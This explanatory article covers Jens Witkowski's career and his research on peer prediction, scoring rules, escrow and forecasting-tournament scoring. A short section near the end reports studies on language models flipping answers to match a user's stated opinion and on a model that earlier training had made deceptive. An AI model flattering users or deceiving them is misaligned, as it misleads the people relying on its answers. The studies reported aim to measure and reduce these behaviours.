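# Jens Witkowski: career and work on peer prediction and forecasting competitions

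## Who is Jens Witkowski, and what problem does he work on?

Jens Witkowski is a computer scientist who designs payment and prize rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. At the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, he holds an associate professorship that spans computer science and management. His field is mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would bring it about. He wants to get honest information from a crowd, such as ratings of a hotel or probabilities for a political event. A rule is incentive compatible if each participant can do no better than to report truthfully, and strictly incentive compatible if any other report leaves them worse off.

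How hard this is depends on whether anyone will ever learn the answer. Witkowski spent his first years as a researcher on reports that nobody can check, such as a guest's account of a hotel stay. An election forecast, by contrast, can be checked against the result on election day.

### Career

Witkowski received his diploma in computer science, with a minor in economics, from the University of Freiburg in May 2009. He then joined Bernhard Nebel's research group on the foundations of artificial intelligence there, according to his old staff page, *Prof. Dr. Jens Witkowski*. He had already worked on honest reputation feedback in a 2008 student project, the earliest entry in the university's publication list for him, and his 2009 diploma thesis was on the same theme.

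On 1 September 2010 he became a fellow at Harvard's engineering school, working with the computer scientist David Parkes. The fellowship ended on 31 May 2012 according to the Freiburg page, but in 2014 according to Frankfurt School's biography, *Jens Witkowski*. The Freiburg page is in the present tense, so it was written during the fellowship. May 2012 was probably the planned end, and an extension would explain the later date. He received his doctorate, also from Freiburg, in 2014, though the bibliography dblp lists the thesis, *Robust peer prediction mechanisms*, under 2015.

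Witkowski then held two postdoctoral posts, for which Frankfurt School gives no dates. One was at the University of Pennsylvania with the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. He was at Pennsylvania in April 2015, when he lectured at Duke University. The other post was at ETH Zurich's Institute for Machine Learning, where his mentor was Andreas Krause, according to The Org's *Jens Witkowski*. The two published together in 2017. Witkowski moved to Frankfurt in August 2018, first as assistant professor, and his courses there have included introductions to programming and data science.

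### Paying for a forecast

Meteorologists worked out how to reward honest probability forecasts in the 1950s, as Witkowski, Freeman, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. They used proper scoring rules, which score a forecast against the outcome so that forecasters get the highest expected score by stating their true beliefs. In his Duke lecture, *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction* (2015), Witkowski introduced the idea using a formula that lacks this property.

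Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.6 and reports a probability y. A linear rule gives her a score of y if the event occurs and 1 − y if it does not. Her expected score is 0.6y + 0.4(1 − y) = 0.4 + 0.2y, which is highest when y is 1. She therefore expects 0.52 if she reports her true belief and 0.60 if she claims to be certain. Under this rule, any forecaster who thinks the event is more likely than not maximizes her expected score by reporting 1.

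The quadratic scoring rule, or Brier rule, pays 1 − (y − x)², where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The same forecaster now expects

0.6 × (1 − (y − 1)²) + 0.4 × (1 − y²) = −y² + 1.2y + 0.4,

which peaks at y = 0.6 with a value of 0.76. Another way to write it is 0.76 − (y − 0.6)². In this form the price of a misreport is visible: it is the square of the distance between what she reports and what she believes. Saying 0.7 costs her only 0.01, while claiming certainty costs 0.16.

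This holds for a forecaster who receives her own score as payment. It can fail in a contest where only the top scorer wins anything, a problem Witkowski worked on later in his career.

### Paying for a report that nobody can check

A hotel stay has no verifiable outcome to use as x in the formula. Peer prediction uses another participant's report instead. It pays people for reports that cannot be checked, based on how well each report predicts the other participant's. This works only if experiences are correlated, so that one guest's stay gives some information about the next guest's.

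In Witkowski's example, 30% of hotels are good and 70% are bad. A guest has a good stay with probability 0.6 at a good hotel and 0.1 at a bad one. A guest's private experience is her signal. After a good stay, she raises her probability that the hotel is good from 0.3 to 0.72, so she expects another guest to have a good stay with probability 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.46. After a bad stay, she expects another guest to have a good stay with probability 0.18.

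The obvious scheme, paying a guest $2 if her report agrees with another guest's and nothing otherwise, fails because it can reward lying. A guest who enjoyed her stay expects $0.92 from saying so and $1.08 from claiming that it was bad. Her good stay raised her estimate of the chance that the next guest will also have one, which would otherwise have been 0.25, but the estimate is still below one half, so she expects to earn more by siding with the likely majority. People who know something that most others do not would give the most informative reports, but they also have the strongest reason to hide what they know.

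Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the classical repair in 2005. The operator of the site treats the second guest's report as the event and the first guest's report as a forecast of that event. If she reports a good stay, the operator enters 0.46 on her behalf; if she reports a bad one, 0.18. A proper scoring rule does the rest. With the quadratic rule and one dollar per point, the payments are:

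| First guest's report | Second guest reports good | Second guest reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good (entered as 0.46) | $0.71 | $0.79 |
| Bad (entered as 0.18) | $0.33 | $0.97 |

After a good stay, she now expects $0.75 from honesty and $0.67 from lying. After a bad stay, she expects $0.85 and $0.77. Honesty pays about eight cents more in both cases, which is the square of the difference between 0.46 and 0.18. If eight cents is too little to outweigh a bribe, the operator can scale up all the payments.

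The weak point is converting "good" to 0.46, which requires the operator to know how common good hotels are and how often each kind of hotel pleases its guests. The guests must also share these figures. This is the common prior assumption, that all participants start from the same probabilities about the world and about how signals arise. Suppose the operator computes the payments above, but one guest thinks that only 10% of hotels are good. After a good stay, she thinks the probability that the next guest will also have one is 0.30. That is closer to 0.18 than to 0.46, so she expects to earn more by reporting a bad stay.

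Honest reporting is also only one of the equilibria. If every guest always reports a bad stay, no guest can gain by being the only one to report differently, and each collects $0.97, compared with an average of about $0.83 when all are honest. Witkowski told the Duke class that multiple equilibria of this kind are unavoidable, citing work by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen.

### Honest feedback in online markets

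Witkowski came to these methods through online ratings. Jurca and Faltings had explained in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* why a site might pay for reviews. Unpaid reviewers are an unrepresentative sample of customers, and some lie for outside gain. A payment can compensate reviewers for their effort and make an honest review worth more to them than a false one.

Earlier schemes assumed that product quality stays fixed. Witkowski dropped that assumption in *Eliciting Honest Reputation Feedback in a Markov Setting* (2009). His example was a website that sends users to several servers holding copies of the same file and wants to publish each server's current download speed. He modelled each server as moving between hidden states with known probabilities, while each user sees only a noisy signal of the current state. In his numerical example, the expected payment per report was 0.13,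 compared with 0.43 in a fixed-quality model with the same overall share of slow downloads, though the saving shrank for later reports. He also found a way to avoid the unwanted equilibria, which requires only that the operator can test a server once at its own expense. The operator scores the first user against that measurement and each later user against the previous user. Honesty is then the first user's best choice, which makes it the second user's best choice, and so on.

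Auction sites such as eBay posed a harder problem, because the seller decides what the buyer experiences: he is paid first and can then keep the goods. In *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2010), Witkowski proved that peer prediction fails in the basic version of this setting. If all buyers know the seller's strategy, their experiences are independent, so a buyer whose parcel never came is no better able to predict whether the next buyer's will arrive.

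He restored the link by letting buyers assign some probability to the seller being a person who always cooperates. A good experience then counts as slight evidence for that type, and Witkowski proved that truthful payments exist exactly when this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The link can be very weak, however. Suppose buyers give the always-cooperating type a 10% chance, such a seller satisfies 90% of buyers, and an ordinary seller satisfies 70%. The next buyer's chance of satisfaction is then 72.5% after a good experience and 70.7% after a bad one. This gap is under two points, compared with 28 in the hotel example, and a smaller gap requires larger payments to outweigh a given reason to lie. According to work on reputation that Witkowski cites, the link also weakens in the long run, because occasional cheating reveals an ordinary seller's type and buyers' belief in the cooperative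 type fades.

Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms*, abandoned published ratings. Instead, the buyer pays an intermediary, who forwards the money to the seller only if the buyer reports that the item arrived as described. Refunding buyers who complain would encourage everyone to complain, a problem Witkowski and his coauthors saw in the Buyer Protection scheme that eBay had introduced in September 2010. They therefore let another buyer's report decide the refund. If the other buyer complains, the first buyer gets her whole payment back, whatever happened to her own parcel.

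For example, a buyer might value an item at $120 and win it for $100 from a seller whose parcels arrive as described 95% of the time. She expects $114 in value and $5 in refunds, so after paying $100 her expected gain is $19, which is 95% of the $20 difference between her value and the price. Her expected gain is positive exactly when she values the item at more than its price, so she can bid her true value. Without the refund, she would bid less to allow for lost parcels, and some worthwhile sales would not happen. The seller expects $95 if he sends the item and nothing if he keeps it. On average, the refunds exactly equal the money withheld from sellers, and the intermediary doesn't need to know the seller's costs or the buyers' valuations.

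A buyer's report doesn't affect her own refund, so she gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out this weak incentive. Witkowski and colleagues had a second version that makes the incentives strict by adding a peer prediction payment, but it again requires the intermediary to know a common prior, this time about how accurately sellers describe their goods.

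The other threat is collusion between a seller and a buyer. The seller sends nothing, the buyer reports a perfect delivery, and the pair keep the purchase price along with a free chance of a refund. To stop the pair from influencing that chance, Witkowski and his coauthors matched each buyer with someone who had bought from a different seller. They relied on sales fees to make the fraud unprofitable. eBay charged 9% at the time, more than the share of sales they expected to go wrong. But it capped the fee at $100, which is 2% of the price of a $5,000 item, so the protection was much weaker for expensive goods.

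### From trust to peer prediction

In 2011 Witkowski still planned to write his thesis on trust. In his outline, *Trust Mechanisms for Online Systems*, he set out to avoid three assumptions behind existing reputation systems: that buyers report honestly unprompted, that sellers stay in the market indefinitely, and that a seller with a ruined record cannot open a new account. Escrow removed the need for the last two. More generally, he wanted to assume as little as possible about what participants know of one another's valuations, costs and beliefs.

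That aim became the subject of Witkowski's thesis. On 5 June 2011, he and Parkes presented *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs* at a workshop in San Jose. In the fuller version, *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), they described the common prior as a significant obstacle to using the classical method. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, also from 2012, still assumed that participants share a prior but no longer required the operator to know it.

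## How did his doctoral work reward honesty when nobody can check the answer?

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), published in 2004, already offered a way to pay for uncheckable reports without knowing the common prior. Each participant reports what she experienced and predicts what share of the others will report a good experience. BTS then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

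In his Duke lecture, Witkowski used the example of asking people whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. People who know that it isn't expect to be in the minority, while people who think it is have little reason to expect disagreement. The group therefore underestimates how many will say no, so Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) rewards that answer more.

The 2012 papers by Witkowski and Parkes use the same set of figures, which one of the papers applies to buyers of a digital camera. A camera model is good with probability 0.7. A good model pleases 80% of its buyers and a bad one 10%. Before her camera arrives, a buyer expects another buyer of the same model to be pleased with probability 0.59. This rises to 0.764 if her own camera pleases her and falls to 0.339 if it disappoints her.

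In a very large group, a pleased buyer expects 76.4% of the others to be pleased too. She knows that disappointed buyers will predict that only 33.9% are pleased, which lowers the group's average prediction to 63.1% (BTS uses a geometric mean). She therefore expects her honest answer to be more common than predicted. BTS scores an answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so she expects ln(0.764/0.631) = 0.191 for answering honestly and −0.243 for claiming to be disappointed. A second score rewards the accuracy of her prediction.

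### Why small groups break it

With only three people, the same buyer does better by lying. Witkowski and Parkes calculated that she expects −0.450 from answering honestly and 0.298 from claiming to be disappointed.

The cause is a correction that Prelec needed to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which in effect adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to the count. In a group of three, each comparison uses just one real report, so the measured share of good reports can only be one third or two thirds. A pleased buyer and her pleased neighbour both predict that 0.764 of reports will be good. Even when they agree, the measured share is only 0.667, so "good" counts as less common than predicted and "bad" counts as more common, at 0.333 against a predicted 0.236.

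Larger groups can have the same problem. The minimum group size depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know, so the operator can't tell whether a given group is large enough. An honest participant can also expect to lose money, as in this example, and a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 can bring an unlimited loss.

### The robust version

The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum (RBTS) asks the same two questions but scores the answers differently. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl have bought the same camera. The operator works out Anna's payment as follows:

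1. Take Ben's prediction, y. If Anna reports a good camera, raise it by δ; if she reports a bad one, lower it by δ. The shift δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.
2. Treat the shifted number as a forecast of Carl's report and score it with the quadratic rule.
3. Score Anna's own prediction against Carl's report in the same way, and add the two scores.

Her own prediction is scored as an ordinary forecast with a proper scoring rule, so she should state it honestly. Her report about the camera affects only the shifted number. The table compares the two numbers she can produce with what she would believe about Carl if she also knew Ben's experience.

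| Ben's experience | Ben's prediction | Shifted up (Anna says good) | Shifted down (Anna says bad) | Anna's belief if pleased | Anna's belief if disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 0.764 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| Disappointed | 0.339 | 0.678 | 0.000 | 0.664 | 0.172 |

Suppose Anna is pleased. If Ben is pleased too, her belief is 0.795, and saying "good" gives 1.000, which is closer to it than the 0.528 she would get by saying "bad". If Ben is disappointed, her belief is 0.664, and saying "good" gives 0.678, which is much closer than the 0 she would get by saying "bad". She doesn't know whether Ben is pleased, but saying "good" brings the number closer to her belief in both cases. If Anna is disappointed, saying "bad" brings it closer in both cases.

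The quadratic rule penalizes the squared distance between a forecaster's report and her belief, so if Anna can choose only between two numbers, she wants the one nearer her belief. The logarithmic rule that BTS uses does not always favor the nearer number. If Anna is pleased, she expects an information score of 0.79 from honesty and 0.664 from lying, averaged over Ben's two possible experiences. Her prediction adds 0.82 either way.

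The general proof uses the same comparison. Ben's prediction draws only on his own experience. Adding Anna's experience should raise the estimate above Ben's prediction if hers was good and lower it if hers was bad. Of two numbers equally far above and below Ben's prediction, the one matching Anna's honest report is therefore closer to the updated estimate. Witkowski and Parkes proved that honesty is strictly best in any group of three or more if the others are honest and everyone shares a prior. Scores always lie between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay in. An operator can also score people in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's reports straight away.

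RBTS handles only yes-or-no experiences. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended it to more than two possible answers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. Their version also assumes that having an experience makes a person think others are more likely to have it.

### When everyone misreports

Like classical peer prediction, RBTS has equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl all say "good" and predict that 100% of the others will too. Each scores 2 points, the maximum, so none of them can gain by deviating. Honest participants average about 1.60 points with the camera figures.

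Witkowski and Parkes offered a partial remedy for joint lying in groups of four or more. They fix a total budget, exclude one person at random, run RBTS on the rest and give the excluded person whatever is left. The group's total pay is then the same however its members behave, so a joint lie can't raise everyone's pay, but it doesn't lower it either.

Participants can agree to swap the labels, so that pleased buyers say "bad" and disappointed buyers say "good". If 59% of buyers like a camera and everyone swaps, an operator who doesn't know the prior sees the same reports as if 41% liked it and everyone were honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) showed in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, for any non-trivial mechanism of this kind, there are settings in which swapping pays at least as well as honesty. They designed a mechanism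 under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which all participants use the same strategy, apart from these swaps. They regard swapping as unnatural because it takes extreme coordination.

Blind agreement needs much less coordination. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) called such uninformative equilibria an "Achilles heel" of the field. They built on a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh that gives participants several similar tasks. It pays two people when their answers to the same task agree and deducts payment when their answers to different tasks agree. People who always say "good" agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn nothing on average. Shnayder and colleagues note that laboratory evidence on whether participants end up in bad equilibria is mixed, but they find the evidence that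 the problem matters compelling.

Shnayder and colleagues, who include Parkes, also preferred mechanisms that ask only for the experience, because people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". This counts against both BTS and RBTS. An experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provides some evidence the other way, since BTS produced the best answers of all the incentive schemes tested. That result may not carry over to RBTS, which asks the same questions as BTS but pays differently.

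### Participants who disagree from the start

RBTS still requires Anna, Ben and Carl to share a prior. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested that an operator could estimate a prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes objected in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that this is circular, because the estimate is right only if customers already rated honestly without payment, in which case there was no problem to solve. Even a good estimate wouldn't give all the customers the same prior.

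They solved this by asking each person for one report before her experience and another after it. In the first of their two mechanisms, both reports are probabilities. When a buyer orders the camera, she estimates the probability that another buyer will be pleased with it, and she does so again after using it. If her estimate rises, the operator infers that she was pleased; if it falls, that she was disappointed. The operator scores both of her estimates against another buyer's experience, inferred in the same way.

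Suppose a buyer reports 0.59 and then, after a disappointing experience, 0.34. Under the quadratic rule, she earns 1.40 if the other buyer was pleased and 1.54 if he was disappointed. (The paper gives 1.54 for a pleased second buyer, apparently by mistake.) The operator infers her experience from her reports, but this inference doesn't affect her own payment, so she has no reason to distort either number. Two participants are enough, and neither needs to know what the other believes.

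The earlier report is essential because the operator can't tell from a belief of 0.34 alone whether the buyer was pleased or disappointed. A disappointed buyer who first thought there was a 70% chance that the model was good would hold that belief, and so would a pleased buyer who first put the chance at about 6%. If the operator asked for everything afterwards, the disappointed buyer could claim the second history and earn the same amount, but she can't do this once she has committed to 0.59.

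A shop or travel site can easily ask customers at the time of booking, before they have formed an opinion, but pollsters reach people who already hold one. RBTS is still usable for polls if one accepts its assumption of a shared prior.

### One probability instead of two

In the second mechanism, the participant's later report is "good" or "bad" instead of a probability. The operator again shifts a prediction up or down, but this time it is the participant's own earlier prediction. Unlike in RBTS, her first report affects the payment for her second, so she may gain by distorting the first. Witkowski and Parkes calculated the best distortion and built it into the formula, so that she can simply tell the truth.

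In the compact version, the operator enters the number

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx,

where y is her earlier prediction and x is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and scores it against the other buyer's report. With δ = 0.2 and y = 0.59, a disappointed buyer's honest report turns into 0.354, close to her actual belief of 0.339. A pleased buyer's turns into 0.754, against a belief of 0.764.

The operator has to choose a δ no larger than the gap between any participant's belief after a good experience and their belief after a bad one. That gap is 0.42 in the camera example, so 0.2 is safe. It would not be safe for a buyer who starts at 0.50 and moves only to 0.52 or 0.48. Her honest reports would turn into 0.70 or 0.30, each 0.18 away from her belief. If she instead claimed an initial belief of 0.17 and said "good" whatever happened, the result would be 0.50, only 0.02 away from her belief. The operator therefore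 needs to know a minimum effect of the experience on beliefs, but nothing else about the participants' priors, while the mechanism with two probabilities doesn't require even that minimum.

Both mechanisms are limited to yes-or-no experiences. Witkowski and Parkes considered this acceptable for questions like "would you recommend this hotel?" or for flagging spam, and doubted that ordinary users would report full probability distributions anyway. They suggested showing users a scale from 0 to 10 instead of asking directly for the single probability. By their account, nobody had yet applied peer prediction in practice.

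### Effort and learning the prior

The schemes described so far assume that participants already have their information and only decide whether to reveal it. But a paid worker may prefer not to look at the task at all. In *Dwelling on the Negative* (2013), Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues studied workers who rank two objects, prefer to avoid effort, and differ in how likely they are to identify the right order. They returned to the simple scheme of paying workers who agree, and considered charging those who disagree.

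Charging workers for disagreement can increase the reward for effort. Two workers who are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time, while someone who guesses agrees half the time. If agreement pays $1 and there is no charge, effort raises the expected payment from $0.50 to $0.68, a gain of $0.18. With a $1 charge for disagreement, guessing earns nothing on average and effort earns $0.36, so the gain doubles. The minority problem from the hotel example doesn't arise for a worker who initially considers both orders equally likely, because any evidence makes her own answer the more likely one.

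The other 2013 paper, Witkowski and Parkes's *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*, removed the prediction question for participants who share a prior. It replaced Ben's prediction with the observed share of good reports, which should approach 0.59 for the camera. Shifting works from any starting point between the two possible beliefs, 0.339 and 0.764, so a rough estimate is enough. The operator holds back payments until the estimate is accurate enough, and the paper bounds the number of reports this takes. Shnayder and colleagues credit the paper as the first work to combine learning with peer prediction.

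Frankfurt School describes Witkowski's work with Parkes in the same words as the title of his thesis, *Robust peer prediction mechanisms*, so the thesis most likely centers on the work on priors that the operator doesn't know or the participants don't share.

### A geometric view

After his doctorate, Witkowski and the computer scientist Rafael Frongillo looked for a general description of such payment rules. They published *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms* in 2016 and another paper in 2017. In a "minimal" mechanism, participants report only their experience.

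With yes-or-no answers, a participant's belief about another person's report can be expressed as the probability that the other person will say "good". Any payment rule sets a cutoff probability above which reporting "good" pays more and below which reporting "bad" does. The rule is truthful if a participant's belief is above the cutoff after a good experience and below it after a bad one. Paying equally for either kind of agreement sets the cutoff at 0.5. This works for the camera, where the beliefs are 0.764 after a good experience and 0.339 after a bad one, but fails for the hotel, where they are 0.46 and 0.18. Paying $7 when two guests agree on "good" and $3 when they agree on "bad" lowers the cutoff to 0.3, which makes the hotel scheme truthful.

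With more possible answers, the line becomes a space of probability distributions and the cuts become boundaries between regions. Frongillo and Witkowski showed that these regions must form a power diagram, according to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021). Each answer has a point and a weight, and a belief belongs to the answer with the smallest value of squared distance to its point minus its weight. Designing a truthful rule then means finding a diagram that puts each belief in the right region.

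### Richer experiences than yes or no

A reader's impression of an essay is more detailed than "good" or "bad", even if the form allows only those two answers. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) studied RBTS and three other mechanisms when students perceive quality on a continuous scale and the teacher tells them to say "good" above a certain bar. They found that, for most bars, following this instruction is not an equilibrium.

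In their main example, perceived quality follows a bell curve around 0 and is the sum of a shared component and equally large individual noise. If the teacher sets the bar at 1, a student who places an essay at the bar believes that a second student will say "good" with probability 0.34. She expects a third student's prediction to be only 0.29 on average, because that student's impression is probably less favourable than hers. Under RBTS with a fixed shift, she gains by saying "good", which moves this prediction up, and so do students who place an essay slightly below the bar. They begin to say "good" too, and the bar falls until it reaches 0, where half of all essays pass.

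RBTS does better here than paying for agreement, under which the threshold for "good" drifts until everyone gives the same answer. But the teacher can't choose a demanding threshold. Several stable thresholds can exist if quality clusters around three or more levels. Frongillo and colleagues also give the teacher some choice of threshold with a different mechanism, which asks for finer grades and converts them to "good" or "bad" afterwards.

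### Language models as participants

In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used BTS and RBTS to train a language model in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe. They gave the model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and sampled a group of responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how the group would answer. Training reinforced the responses that scored best relative to their group and did not require knowing the correct answers.

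With BTS as the reward, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. RBTS didn't reduce sycophancy, either in its plain form or in the randomized form with a fixed budget. From the theory, one would expect the opposite, since RBTS has the stronger guarantee for small groups.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that an extra reward for rarer answers explains why some mechanisms worked and others didn't. BTS and Peer Truth Serum, which has no prediction question, both give this reward, and both worked. RBTS doesn't give it. The randomized form failed even though it removes the higher rewards available in bad equilibria, which supports their view that those rewards don't cause the failures. But they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset. The guarantee for RBTS also applies to participants who reason about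 their best reply, and a model in training may not behave that way.

Other work on language models uses the general idea of peer prediction without Witkowski's mechanisms. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) cite RBTS but use a method by Schoenebeck and Yu, which rewards an answer for helping a separate model predict other answers. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and restored most of its truthfulness by training it with rewards from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. They too considered the shared prior the main obstacle to practical use. Witkowski and Parkes had addressed it by asking each participant for a belief in advance. Qiu and colleagues instead proved that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pool of participants and predicting models is large and varied enough.

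## What did he find with the forecasting researchers at Penn and ETH Zurich?

At the University of Pennsylvania, Witkowski joined the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university groups gave probabilities for about 500 questions, such as whether a world leader would stay in power, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, and Penn's team won. Each season, the project called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and invited them to work in small teams.

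In his Duke lecture, Witkowski said the project had about 10,000 active forecasters and 140 questions a year. He also listed practical problems that a textbook scoring rule doesn't account for: forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, many skip questions, and some questions stay open much longer than others.

The project addressed these problems through its scoring, which Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) describe in *Small steps to accuracy*. It scored each forecaster on every day a question was open and carried her last forecast forward until she changed it. She received her group's average score for questions she skipped and for days before her first forecast. This gave her a reason to answer the questions on which she expected to beat the average, and to revise whenever she could improve. The project reversed the quadratic rule, so that 0 is the best possible score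 and 2 is the worst. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

### Scoring a forecast before the outcome is known

Scores of this kind can't be computed until the outcome is known. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of whether humans will have traveled to Mars by 2030. Few forecasters would wait that long to be paid, or trust the site to exist by then. The delay is also a problem when forecasting a US presidential election. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters improves a combined forecast, but all 50 states vote on the same day, so nobody learns who was accurate in time to weight their forecasts.

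Witkowski wrote the paper with Krause in Zurich, Lyle Ungar at Penn and Pavel Atanasov, a former Penn postdoc. They proposed a proxy scoring rule, which scores a forecast against an estimate of the event's probability that is already available. With the quadratic rule, a forecast y earns

1 − (y − proxy)².

They proved that this rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy's expected value equals the true probability, though any single proxy may be wrong.

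Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.6 and thinks the proxy is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. If she reports 0.6, she scores 0.99 either way. If she reports 0.7, she scores 0.96 or 1, which averages 0.98. Misreporting therefore lowers her expected score by 0.01, the same as under the ordinary quadratic rule. The proxy's variance also lowers her expected score, but she can't influence it, so she does best by reporting 0.6.

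The actual outcome is a special case of such a proxy. In the example, it would be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which is right on average but much noisier than the proxy above, with a variance of 0.24 compared with 0.01. A good proxy can therefore give a steadier score than the actual outcome would.

### A proxy made from the crowd

For their test, Witkowski and his coauthors built the proxy from the forecasts themselves. They took the average forecast m for a question and pushed it away from 0.5 to get the extremized mean,

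m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α).

With α = 1, the proxy is the plain average. They used α = 2, which had worked best in earlier seasons. If the average forecast is 0.7, the proxy is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. A forecaster who said 0.9 scores 0.997, one who said 0.7 scores 0.979, and one who said 0.5 scores 0.881.

Extremizing makes sense because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each flip it once in private. Anyone who sees heads should forecast 0.68 for the next flip. If both report 0.68, both saw heads, and the right forecast is about 0.76. The average is still 0.68, and raising it to 0.76 takes an α of about 1.56. If both had watched the same flip, the average would already be right. The best α therefore depends on how much the forecasters'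 information overlaps, which an operator has to estimate from past data.

### Picking the better of two forecasters

The test used the tournament's third season, which had 515 forecasters and more than 48,000 forecasts on 100 questions. Witkowski and his coauthors turned every question into a yes-or-no question, averaged each person's forecasts from the first week, and dropped two questions that closed within about a week. That left 426 forecasters and 5,728 forecasts on 98 questions.

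They then asked how often proxy scores identify the better of two forecasters. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and picked the winner by real outcomes. They drew up to 30 other questions and used them to pick a winner twice, once by proxy score and once by real outcomes. They then checked how often each pick matched the first winner.

With 30 questions, real outcomes matched the first winner 71% of the time, and proxy scores did so 65% of the time. But the first winner is not always the better forecaster. If two sets of 30 questions agree only 71% of the time, each must pick the better forecaster about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. Correcting for this, Witkowski and his coauthors estimated that proxy scores pick the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes.

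Proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes when there were four questions or fewer, probably because they are less noisy. They also did well at predicting who would score better on the same questions once those resolved. They identified the eventual winner 71% of the time, as often as real outcomes from 30 other questions did. This is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to weight forecasts on questions that are still open.

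The results come from very active forecasters. Only 210 of roughly 90,000 possible pairs had at least 60 questions in common, and the average forecaster in the filtered data answered about 13 questions.

### Can forecasters game the proxy?

Witkowski and his coauthors acknowledged that a proxy made from forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, so the rule is not perfectly proper. They saw signs of this in their data, where proxy scores seemed to level off below the accuracy of real outcomes as the number of questions grew. They argued that a forecaster could exploit the bias only if she knew what it was, which they thought "perhaps unlikely".

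That reply is weaker for a forecaster who knows something the crowd doesn't. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.9 but expects an average forecast of 0.6, which gives a proxy of 0.69. She expects a score of about 0.96 if she reports honestly and 1 if she reports 0.69. Like the hotel guest with a minority opinion, she can tell from her private information which way the proxy is wrong. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore makes the case for honesty conditional on respondents considering the combined estimate better than their own belief.

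Forecasters could also agree on a false answer, as in peer prediction. Witkowski and his coauthors left the study of incentives to future experiments. Their test shows how well proxy scores measure accuracy when forecasters are rewarded in another way, so it doesn't show how people would behave if their pay depended on the proxy.

### Later tests and surrogate scoring

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested proxy scores on 14 datasets: four from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later IARPA competition, and seven from MIT studies with questions on topics such as state capitals and art prices. They scored every forecaster without using the outcomes, kept roughly the top 10% on each question, and averaged those forecasters' predictions. With the extremized mean as the proxy, this average was significantly more accurate on seven datasets, and significantly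 less accurate on two, than the average of everyone's forecasts.

In the first Good Judgment dataset, the selection cut the average forecast's error from 0.206 to 0.133 on the 0-to-2 scale. On one set of 50 MIT questions, it raised the error from 0.452 to 0.574. The majority answer was right on only 58% of those questions, so the proxy often favored people who made the same mistake as the majority.

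Surrogate scoring tries to remove such bias. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022), use another forecaster's answer as a stand-in for the outcome, estimate how often such answers are wrong, and correct the score accordingly. If the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the corrected score is

(0.8 × score if the stand-in is right − 0.2 × score if it is wrong) / 0.6.

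The ordinary quadratic rule would score a forecast of 0.9 at 0.99 if the event occurs and 0.19 if it doesn't. The corrected score is 1.257 when the stand-in is yes and −0.077 when it is no. If the event occurs, the stand-in is yes 80% of the time, so the expected corrected score is 0.99, the same as the score based on the real outcome.

The operator estimates the error rates from the forecasts too, by counting how often one, two or three randomly chosen people all say yes across many questions and solving for the rates that would produce those counts. This requires questions that are alike in advance, forecasters whose information is independent given the true outcome, and knowing whether yes or no is the more common outcome. Under these assumptions, and with enough questions and forecasters, forecasting honestly is the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each person treats all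 questions the same way.

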